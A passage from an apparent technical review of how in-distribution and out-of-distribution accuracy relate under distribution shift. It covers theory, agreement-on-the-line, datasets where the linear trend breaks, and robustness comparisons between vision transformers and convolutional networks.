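The error term is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension. If η/(γσ) is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, the bound is about 0.14 in 100 dimensions, so the model with 95% ID accuracy could score anywhere from 84.5% to 90.1% under the shift. In 100,000 dimensions the bound is about 0.004, and the range narrows to between 87.4% and 87.6%.

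In simulations, nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers. But the model is too simple to reproduce real results. Its line passes through 50% on both axes, so a classifier with in-distribution accuracy above 50% cannot have out-of-distribution accuracy below 50%. AlexNet, however, fell from 56.5% on ImageNet to 44.0% on ImageNetV2.

### What breaks the line

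The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can choose Δ to lower its accuracy, and two classifiers with equal ID accuracy may then have very different OOD accuracy. Pre-training can also break the independence if the pre-training data carry information about Δ. The model can then learn to handle the shift and land above the line.

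The spread of the data must also keep its shape. For example, one feature might have class centres at +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a finer feature might have centres at +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is right 84% of the time. If a shift adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features, accuracy falls to 76% with the coarse feature and to 54% with the fine one, because the noise is much larger than the distance between the fine feature's class centres. If the shift instead doubles the variance of each feature, both accuracies fall to 76%.

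Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. When they added Gaussian noise that was equally strong in every direction, the linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy was poor (R² = 0.44). When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that it was strongest in the directions where the images varied most, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance is one cause of departures from the line. Covariance cannot fully explain them, because every corruption they compared gave a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and they could not explain why.

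Random guessing can also move a model off the line. A CIFAR-10 model with 95% ID accuracy and 87.9% OOD accuracy would lie on a realistic line for CIFAR-10.1, the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. If it guesses at random on half of all pictures, its accuracies fall to 52.5% and 48.9%. An ordinary model with 52.5% ID accuracy would be expected to score 43.5% under the shift, so the guessing model has an effective robustness of +5.4 points. Its relative robustness is −39 points, which shows that guessing made it less accurate under the shift. Miller and colleagues note that such mixtures rule out a universal law. They conjecture instead that on shifts such as ImageNetV2, models trained in the ordinary way on ID data alone stay within one point of the curve.

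### Models that make the same mistakes

The Gaussian model makes strong assumptions about the data. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) starts instead from the observation that classifiers tend to fail on the same pictures. It defines the dominance probability of two models as the chance that the less accurate one is right on a picture that the more accurate one gets wrong. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made mistakes independently, their dominance probability would be 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs, so the more accurate model was right on most of the pictures that the less accurate one got right.

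This is not enough to produce a line. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones get right. If the shifted test set contains many more pictures that only the weakest model gets wrong, the scores could become 50%, 90% and 90%. The middle model would then be 20 points above the line through the other two. Mania and Sra therefore also require the shift to be moderate, meaning that for any three models, the share of pictures with a given pattern of right and wrong answers must not change too much.

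Together, the two conditions limit how far a model can stray from the line. For the same three models and a shift as large as ImageNetV2's, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. If the models made mistakes independently, it could be more than 16 points off.

These bounds are much looser than the observed trend, where every model was within about a point of the probit line. They are even weaker for CIFAR-10, although the line fits just as well there, because some rare patterns of answers became far more common on the rebuilt test set. Model similarity therefore explains why a rough trend is likely, but not why the observed trend is so exact. Mania and Sra also leave open whether models resemble each other because of their training data, their architectures or something else.

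Under their account, a more robust model family would have to get right many pictures that more accurate models get wrong, or be good at a kind of picture that is much more common after the shift. A new architecture that makes the usual mistakes less often would only move further along the line.

### Agreement on the line

Researchers need labels for the shifted data to draw the line, and labels can be expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, instead used the agreement between two models, which is the share of examples on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. They tested hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 benchmarks. Where accuracy followed a linear trend, agreement between pairs of networks usually followed nearly the same line.

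| Shift | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Agreement: slope, intercept |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 |
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 |

Only for CIFAR-10.2 was the difference in slope statistically significant. On Camelyon17, where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either.

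Researchers can therefore estimate OOD accuracy without OOD labels. They measure agreement for every pair of models on both datasets, convert it to probits, fit a line and apply that line to each model's ID accuracy. For example, ResNet-152's ID accuracy of 78.3% is 0.78 in probits, and the agreement line for ImageNetV2 maps this to 0.49, or an estimated accuracy of 68.7%. The measured accuracy was 67.0%. A refined version that also uses each model's own agreement with the others had an average error of at most 2.1 points on every shift with a strong trend except CIFAR-10.2, where it was 3.9 points. On the two datasets without a strong trend, the error was about 5 points.

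In comparisons of model families, the method is most useful for checking whether a linear baseline is appropriate. The simple version cannot find an unusually robust family because it places every model on the line, which assumes that each has zero effective robustness.

Agreement-on-the-line also needs models that differ enough from each other. Developers often fine-tune many models from a single pre-trained one, and these may be too alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares ways of making them more varied. Only randomly initializing the final layer reliably restored the trend, though mixing models with different pre-training data could also work.

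### Newer theory

Later proofs relax some assumptions of the Gaussian model, but most concern simple models. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) proves that, for one class of shifts, two models with the same ID error also have the same OOD error, regardless of their training-set size, loss function or strength of regularisation. This matches the experiments in which changing these factors moved models only along the line. The relationship holds exactly only in the limit of very large problems, and it need not be a straight line.

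In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) studied networks with a random, fixed first layer. They proved that the lines for error and disagreement can have the same slope but different intercepts, and that one common form of regularisation makes the disagreement line only approximate. If the intercepts differ, an estimate of OOD accuracy from agreement alone could be consistently too high or too low.

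Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, used the same setting as Miller and colleagues. If the shift only rescales the class centres or the noise, the random term disappears and every linear classifier lies exactly on the accuracy line. For agreement to follow a line too, the shift must also not be too large and the models must not be too similar. Agreement also becomes erratic when most of the variation in the data lies in a few directions.

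They tested this with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's internal representations of CIFAR-10 images. Under Gaussian noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy but only 0.78 for agreement, and the variation in the noisy data was indeed concentrated in fewer directions. Weak agreement therefore doesn't always mean that the linear trend in accuracy is weak. The R² for accuracy is also far above the 0.44 that Miller and colleagues found for plain noise on CIFAR-10 with a different set of models, so whether a shift produces a linear trend depends partly on which models are compared.

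### Benchmarks without harmful shortcuts

The line may be common because of the benchmarks researchers use. Reliance on spurious features should raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, which would make the trend slope down rather than up. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance and showed that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still showed the line, so they argue that these datasets are poor tests of robustness to spurious features. A model family could rely heavily on such features and still fall on the line in these datasets.

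The linear trend can hold on average across an OOD test set but break down on groups of similar examples within it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes a method for finding such groups.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports another exception, for shifts that change the relationship between a data source and its labels. ID worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst) predicted OOD worst-group accuracy poorly. However, the comparison used five training runs with different random seeds, and their accuracies may be too similar to show a trend.

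## Datasets where the trend weakens or reverses

Researchers found the baseline curve in particular datasets, and some datasets do not have it. Software will still fit a line to such data and return a value of ρ for every model, so a reader cannot tell from these values alone that the trend is missing.

### Tumour slides from different hospitals

Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients. A model classifies small square patches of slides by whether the centre contains tumour. The roughly 302,000 training patches and the ID test patches come from the same 30 slides, collected at three hospitals. The OOD patches come from ten slides at another hospital, where staff stained and scanned the tissue differently. Half of the patches contain tumour, so random guessing scores 50%.

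Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. Models with equal ID accuracy share the same β(x), whichever curve the analyst fits, so their ρ values can differ by about 45 points here. On ImageNetV2, a ρ of two points was notable.

Miller and colleagues looked for the cause by changing how the models were trained and measuring the linear fit again:

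| Change to training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopping early, at the best ID validation score | – | 0.77 |
| Stopping early, at the best score on a separate OOD validation set | – | 0.46 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes to the training patches | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over ten runs made no difference to the ordinary models, so the scatter is not due to luck in individual runs. Training with colour changes that imitate the stains of different hospitals reduced the scatter most and also raised OOD accuracy, which suggests that staining is a large part of the problem. But every model trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, and weaker models might not follow the same line.

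The small number of slides may also weaken the trend. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so 85,000 patches from ten slides carry much less information than 85,000 unrelated images. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and cats by filling the test sets with altered copies of a few images. The linear fit was poor with one or two distinct images per class and much better with hundreds (R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94). Repetition in the training set weakened the fit less. Because patches from the same slide are not independent, error bars calculated from the number of patches understate the uncertainty of differences in ρ on Camelyon17, including in comparisons of generative classifiers.

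### Camera traps: several lines in one plot

iWildCam contains photographs from motion-triggered cameras, and the task is to name the animal in each, if there is one. The training photographs come from 243 cameras and the OOD photographs from 48 others. Many species are rare, so Miller and colleagues used macro F1 instead of accuracy. This score combines precision and recall for each species, then averages over species.

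Models pre-trained on ImageNet followed a fairly clear line (R² = 0.88), while models trained from scratch followed a different and much looser one (R² = 0.54). Miller and colleagues suggest that models pre-trained on ImageNet learn to cope with unfamiliar camera positions because its photographs are taken from many angles. On FMoW, where all the images are taken from directly overhead, pre-trained models followed the usual line, which is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

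If an analyst fits one line to both pre-trained transformers and convolutional networks trained from scratch, the two groups will differ in ρ. The difference will look like an effect of architecture, but pre-training could account for all of it.

Pre-trained models that used weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, lay above the line of those that did not. This agrees with the Gaussian model, in which a similar penalty can help when a shift changes the data's covariance. Yet the models with the best scores on both test sets used no weight decay, so a biologist would prefer that setting despite its lower ρ. For models trained from scratch, the measurements were too noisy to show whether weight decay mattered.

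The choice of ID test set can also weaken the trend. An earlier version of iWildCam randomly divided pictures from the training cameras between the training and ID test sets. The cameras shoot in bursts, so near-copies of some training pictures ended up in the ID test set. With that version, the trend was far weaker, and the pre-trained models formed an almost vertical band, with similar high ID scores and widely spread OOD scores. The trend is clearer in the newer version, which splits the pictures by date but builds the OOD test set the same way.

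### Accuracy that rises on one test and falls on the other

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, ID accuracy is a poor and potentially misleading guide to OOD accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with ten DenseNet-121 convolutional networks that differed only in the random seed used to train them on Camelyon17. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, longer retraining raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

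The range of ID accuracy was narrow, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These models covered a wider range. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. The decline was clearest in the models trained with the penalty, but ordinary training had already produced a smaller one.

Teney and colleagues then showed how easily a study can miss these falling trends. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten copies in a single plot, the trends vanished and a vertical band appeared. Wenzel and colleagues had seen the same band in an earlier large study and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

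A single spurious feature can create a trade-off between ID and OOD performance. Suppose a model predicts a quantity y, with variance 1, from a feature equal to y plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training data, the best linear rule multiplies the feature by 0.8 and has an average squared error of 0.2. If the noise grows to a standard deviation of 2 after the shift, the same rule has an error of 2.6. Always predicting the mean would give an error of 1 on both tests, so using the feature helps on the first but hurts on the second. Teney and colleagues proved more generally that, in linear regression with several features, adding a spurious feature always lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error if the feature's noise changes enough.

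They found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, using standard training methods:

- On waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, the link between bird and background reverses in the test data. The trade-off was clear.
- It was also clear when a language model sorted scientific abstracts by subject and the test abstracts came from a different period.
- On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the trade-off was pronounced when the whole language model was fine-tuned and minimal when only its last layer was.
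- On yearbook portraits from different decades, the trend was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

The exception was a set of hospital records.

Teney and colleagues therefore warn about how models are selected. Developers commonly keep the version of a model with the best ID validation score. If OOD accuracy peaks earlier in training, they discard the most robust version, and a study that selects every model this way cannot observe the trade-off. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose creators reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. After selection for ID accuracy, all methods scored 98–99% on ID data, which left almost no variation to correlate. The R² of 0.77 for early-stopped models on Camelyon17 needs the same caution, because it describes only models chosen by their ID scores.

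Stopping training early is a harmless way to match networks' ID accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on Camelyon17 it can raise OOD accuracy while lowering ID accuracy. The network whose training stopped earlier may then look more robust in the comparison for that reason alone.

### Wrong labels and spurious features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced a reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They trained a small network to tell whether handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset were below five. Before training, they flipped a share of the labels at random and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained the network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. In the OOD test, the labels were clean and colour predicted them less well.

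With few wrong labels, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. With many, the correlation became negative.

The second experiment used satellite pictures from FMoW, with training data in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. Sanyal and colleagues added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 networks of different depths, widths and settings:

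| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positively correlated |
| Noisy | Yes | Negatively correlated |
| Noisy | No | Positively correlated, but less strongly than with clean labels |

The networks in the last row were narrower, more strongly regularised or stopped early in training. Spurious features alone were therefore not enough to reverse the trend, and neither were noisy labels that the network did not fully fit. Further experiments suggested that the spurious features were also necessary.

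If a picture of a 3 is labelled "five or above", a network can reproduce that label only by using some detail unrelated to the digit. Each wrong label adds to the network's reliance on such details. This may do little harm on ID data, where the details vary as they did in training, but a shift that changes them all in an unlucky direction can change many predictions. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations, larger noisy training sets raised ID accuracy, as usual, but they also contained more wrong labels to memorise, and OOD accuracy fell.

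Their theorem puts a number on the damage for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses k irrelevant features, with weights of size between τ and M. Let γ be the average push of the shift against those weights, σ the spread of the shift in each feature, and C the largest score that the classifier gives to any ID example. An example that it classified as positive then changes to negative with a probability of at least

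1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

The result holds only if C ≤ τγk. With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at k = 20. At k = 40, at least 71% of these examples change sides, and at k = 100 nearly all do. The theorem does not establish how often real networks meet its conditions.

Labels this noisy are also unusual in a benchmark. But FMoW had one of the cleanest trends in Miller and colleagues' study, and the trend on the same kind of image was reversed after a change to the training data. An analyst therefore cannot apply a published baseline curve to models trained on data that was labelled or selected differently.

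### When the right answer changes

In most image benchmarks, a shift changes what the inputs look like but not their correct labels, so a cow on a beach is still labeled a cow. *Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that this makes ordinary training hard to beat, because a single classifier can do well on every source of data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses a related distinction between diversity shift, where the test inputs are of a kind absent from training, and correlation shift, where a spurious link weakens or reverses.

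In tabular data about people, the relationship between inputs and labels can change more easily. For example, two loan applicants with identical entries may differ in whether they repay because one lives in a region with an economic crisis that no column records.

Whether such a change breaks the linear trend depends on which cases the models differ on. Suppose the correct yes-or-no answer flips for 20% of cases. If each model is equally accurate on those cases and on the rest, a model with 80% ID accuracy scores 68% after the shift and one with 90% scores 74%, so the ranking is unchanged. Now suppose two models are both 90% accurate on the unchanged cases, but on the cases that will flip, one is 60% accurate and the other 90%. Their ID accuracies are 84% and 90%, but after the shift they score 80% and 74%, because the second model had learned more of the answers that are now wrong.

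The hospital records that Teney and colleagues used are the nearest real example. A model uses lists of diagnosis and treatment codes to predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital, and the test records come from a different period. ID and OOD performance mostly rose together, and training on equal numbers of each outcome improved both. Results from a single dataset and a handful of methods are weak evidence about tabular data in general, but they show that a change of period in medical records need not reverse the trend.

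### Can a benchmark on the line detect shortcuts?

Salaudeen and colleagues object to benchmarks that follow the linear trend because relying on spurious features does not hurt a model's accuracy under their shifts. These benchmarks therefore cannot distinguish a model that ignores spurious features from one that depends on them.

Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. This shortcut would still work on test images from a second hospital with the same practice, but it would fail on images of patients who have not yet been treated.

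*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that on Coloured MNIST, ordinary methods did well on test sets where colour predicted the digit's label in the usual direction and badly on one where the link was reversed. The gap between the worst result and the typical one stayed large when another source of data with the usual link was added, but became much smaller when the added source had the reversed link.

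Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS. They recommend benchmarks that do not show the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and advise against averaging results across datasets. They also suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a spurious relationship.

These benchmarks measure something useful whether or not they lower the scores of models that rely on shortcuts. FMoW, for example, tests how well models handle satellite pictures from later years, which a government needs to know if it will use a model to classify next year's pictures. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, offer some evidence that the ability to handle such changes and the ability to avoid shortcuts go together. They compared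 26 methods in more than 100,000 training runs on spurious correlations, rare attributes, unseen attributes and combinations of these. Methods that improved results on one kind of shift usually improved them on the others.

Higher general accuracy could produce this pattern without any gain in robustness, and when Taori and colleagues compared values of ρ, they found that robustness to synthetic shifts carried over little to natural ones. Salaudeen and colleagues' argument therefore still applies to claims that a model family avoids shortcuts, but it is much weaker against claims about a particular shift that users will meet.

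A shift that makes shortcuts fail breaks the linear trend, but the trend can also be absent for other reasons. Stanford HAI describes benchmarks without the trend as well-specified and reliable, yet the scatter in Camelyon17's results might come partly from having only ten test slides. Before relying on such a benchmark, researchers need to identify the spurious feature and show that its relationship to the label changes.

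### Reversals inside a test set

A test set on which models follow the linear trend can still contain the kind of shift that Salaudeen and colleagues want. Suppose that as ID accuracy rises by 10 points, accuracy rises by 14 points on one half of the OOD images and falls by 2 points on the other half. Overall OOD accuracy then rises by 6 points, and the plot shows a positive trend.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* reports that the trend reverses on subsets of widely used benchmarks. Its method, OODSelect, searches for OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. The subsets it finds sometimes contain more than half of the test set. Teney and colleagues mention an earlier case, a subset of CIFAR images on which classifiers' accuracy falls as their ID accuracy rises.

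A search through thousands of pictures for negative trends will find some by chance. The subsets are more convincing because their pictures share recognisable content, but an analyst who uses the method should still check that the reversal appears in models not used in the search. If it does, the more accurate family may be the worse choice for some group of patients or places, even when the overall ρ is zero.

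### Checks before reporting ρ

An analyst should plot the models before fitting anything, using a separate colour for each family and including checkpoints from different stages of training. The in-distribution test set should contain no near-copies of training examples.

R² is a weak check because it depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. Suppose OOD accuracies scatter around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the probit scale. If ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, R² is 0.99. If their standard deviation is only 0.1, R² is 0.50, although the line predicts each model's score just as well. Near 80% accuracy, this scatter amounts to almost 3 percentage points, so a 2-point lead would be unremarkable even with an R² of 0.99.

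The spread in OOD accuracy at a fixed ID accuracy is therefore more useful. The analyst can take ordinary models within a point or so of that ID accuracy, including repeated runs with different seeds and settings, and report how far apart their OOD accuracies are. A family's ρ deserves attention only if it is large compared with this spread. On Camelyon17, where the spread is about 45 points, listing every model's ID and OOD accuracies would tell a reader more than any value of ρ.

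Each family also needs a line of its own. Suppose the lines on the probit scale are

Family A: OOD = ID − 0.5

Family B: OOD = 0.7 × ID − 0.2

At 60% ID accuracy, B scores 49% under the shift and A scores 40%, but at 95%, A scores 87% and B scores 83%. The lines cross at 84%, so neither family is more robust overall, and an average ρ would depend on which model sizes the analyst included. When the slopes differ, the analyst should report the advantage at stated ID accuracies, and only over the range that both families cover.

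## Vision transformers and convolutional networks

In 2021, several groups reported that vision transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. Transformers were starting to rival convolutional networks in accuracy, and better robustness would have been a second reason to switch to them.

A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, often three pixels wide, across an image, so each value in its first layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Later layers combine these values over increasingly large areas, eventually covering whole objects. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then use self-attention to update every patch with a weighted mix of information from all patches. The weights depend on what the patches contain.

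### The claim and its comparisons

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers with enough pre-training did considerably better than convolutional networks on corrupted images and images with misleading textures. Shao and colleagues found transformers harder to attack and suggested that convolutions themselves were a weakness.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the models in these studies differed in much more than architecture. A typical study compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters (learned weights), with ViT-B, which has about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, number of epochs (passes through the data) and augmentation (random changes to the training images). The earlier studies did little to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of architecture.

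Bai and colleagues compared a more closely matched pair: ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small transformer with about 22 million parameters. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and DeiT-S reached 76.8% in-distribution accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%. Because these accuracies are so close, a large difference in accuracy under a distribution shift is a difference in effective robustness.

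### Attacks: the advantage disappears

Without special training, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both fell to 0% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. With a much smaller limit of 0.001, accuracy was 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50.

After adversarial training, DeiT-S scored 40.32% under a 100-step attack, and ResNet-50 scored 32.26%. Bai and colleagues traced this gap to the activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to its numbers between layers. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a sharp corner at zero, while transformers usually use GELU, which is smooth. With GELU, ResNet-50 scored 40.27%. It also matched DeiT-S under a stronger group of attacks (35.51% against 35.50%) and was slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures.

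The researchers could not train both networks well with one recipe. Adversarial training of DeiT-S failed with its usual augmentation until they phased the augmentation in over the first ten epochs. DeiT-S trained stably with ResNet-50's recipe but lost more than eight points under attack. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

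A second kind of attack pastes a few textured patches over at most a tenth of the picture. Here DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another and so prepares a model for this kind of attack. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix alone raised its score to 49.1%. Adding RandAug, which applies random distortions, raised it to 52.4%, with an ID accuracy of 76.7%.

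### Shifted pictures: part of it remains

Changes to the training recipe did not close the gap on shifted images. Bai and colleagues used ImageNet-A, corrupted ImageNet images, and Stylized-ImageNet, which keeps objects' shapes but replaces their textures. All values below are percentages, and a lower corruption error is better.

| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Corruption error | Stylized-ImageNet |
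|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, full DeiT recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, RandAug and CutMix | 76.7 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50, RandAug and MixUp | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

(These corruption errors appear to be plain average error rates, not Hendrycks and Dietterich's mean corruption error.)

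Bai and colleagues treated RandAug with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, as the best training recipe for ResNet-50. It lowered in-distribution accuracy by about a point, so the comparison with DeiT-S is not exactly matched. RandAug with CutMix gives a closer match, and DeiT-S still leads by 5.9 points on ImageNet-A and 8.3 on corruptions.

Bai and colleagues also tried distillation, in which one network is trained to match another's outputs. A ResNet-50 trained to match DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S trained to match a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%. They concluded that the advantage came from the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures". The experiment supports the claim that architecture matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because DeiT-S differs from ResNet-50 in many other parts too.

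Developers usually train transformers for 300 epochs. With that schedule, DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, but Bai and colleagues called their own comparison unfair because DeiT-S was also 1.8 points more accurate on ImageNet. They replaced ResNet-50 with ResNet-101, which has about twice as many parameters as DeiT-S but similar ID accuracy (80.2% against 79.9%). DeiT-S's lead on ImageNet-A shrank to 1.6 points (19.2% against 17.6%), but it kept a lead of about three points on each of the other two tests.

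### How ImageNet-A was filtered

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which puts a bend, or knee, in the baseline curve. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to zero whatever their ID accuracy, which is why AlexNet and ResNet-34 both score about 2%. Above that level the curve climbs steeply. In the 300-epoch experiments, ResNets with ID accuracies of 78.1%, 80.2% and 82.1% scored 8.8%, 17.6% and 23.8% on ImageNet-A. Each additional point of ID accuracy therefore came with three or four points on ImageNet-A, so even a small mismatch in ID accuracy can distort a comparison. ResNet-101's ID accuracy was 0.3 points higher than DeiT-S's, which corresponds to about 1.3 points on ImageNet-A. At exactly equal ID accuracy, the transformer's lead would be closer to 3 points than to the measured 1.6.

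Ratios are especially misleading near the knee. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the ways transformers fail, notes that early comparisons were often unfair. It also reports that transformers scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A against 6.5% for comparable convolutional networks, and attributes the gap largely to self-attention's preference for shape. About two points of ID accuracy were enough to double a ResNet's score, so this 4.3-fold difference is not decisive.

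The filter may also favour transformers directly. Suppose the filtering network and two other models each get 24 of every 100 ordinary pictures wrong. One of the two is a close relative of the filtering network and shares 20 of its mistakes, while the other has a different design and shares 16. On the 24 pictures that survive the filter, the relative gets 4 right (17%) and the other model gets 8 right (33%), although they are equally accurate on ordinary pictures. If a relative of the model with the different design had done the filtering, the ranking could have been reversed.

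The images in ImageNet-A were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. A convolutional network is more likely than a transformer to share ResNet-50's mistakes, so some of the transformer's lead on ImageNet-A probably comes from this selection. The selection cannot explain the transformer's leads on corrupted and stylised images, which were not chosen this way.

### Convolutional networks with borrowed parts

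*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) investigates which parts of the transformer were responsible for its robustness. It disputes the 2021 study's conclusion about self-attention, although two of the team had worked on that study.

They first built convolutional networks that matched DeiT-S in computation and ID accuracy, and trained everything with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe. Then they made three changes, none of which involves attention:

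- They cut the picture into 16-pixel patches at the input, as a transformer does.
- They enlarged the sliding grids from 3 to as many as 11 positions across.
- They kept only one activation layer and one normalisation layer (which rescales the numbers passing through) in each block, where a ResNet has three of each.

The version whose ID accuracy is closest to DeiT-S's shows the effect:

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | Corruption error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
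|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Convolutional, before the changes | 79.6 | 12.1 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 29.5 |
| Convolutional, after the changes | 79.9 | 19.3 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 32.8 |

Before the three changes, the convolutional network already matched DeiT-S on renditions and sketches, so DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 on those two tests is no larger than its higher in-distribution accuracy would suggest. On corrupted and stylised pictures, DeiT-S had an advantage at equal accuracy, and the three changes removed it.

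The most informative change was the patches, which lowered ID accuracy in one network from 79.7% to 78.5% but improved all four shifted scores, reducing the corruption error from 50.1 to 44.3. This change in architecture therefore increased both effective and relative robustness. By contrast, Taori and colleagues found that architecture made almost no difference on ImageNetV2, whose pictures resemble ImageNet's much more closely.

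These results show that a network can match DeiT-S on these shifts without self-attention. But Wang and colleagues chose the best of several positions for the remaining activation and normalisation layers using results that included these same shifted tests, and DeiT-S did not benefit from a similar search. They also did not test on ImageNet-A, so their results do not explain the original lead on that test.

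### ConvNeXt and its rivals

ResNet dates from 2015, and by 2022 it was no longer the best convolutional network. ConvNeXt, a newer design, uses many of the transformer's features and training methods but not self-attention. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared it with ViT, with Swin (a transformer that applies attention within small windows) and with BiT, an older ResNet-based family. They kept each model's own training recipe because they thought a shared one had handicapped DeiT in the 100-epoch experiments of 2021. All the models were pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes.

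Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner. They did not match models by ID accuracy, but their results contain some close pairs (all values are percentages):

| Model | Type | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x2 | Convolutional | 78.0 | 66.8 | 48.0 | 27.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.0 | 66.3 | 43.2 | 24.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 85.5 | 75.4 | 62.5 | 52.6 |
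| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 86.3 | 76.8 | 64.6 | 58.2 |

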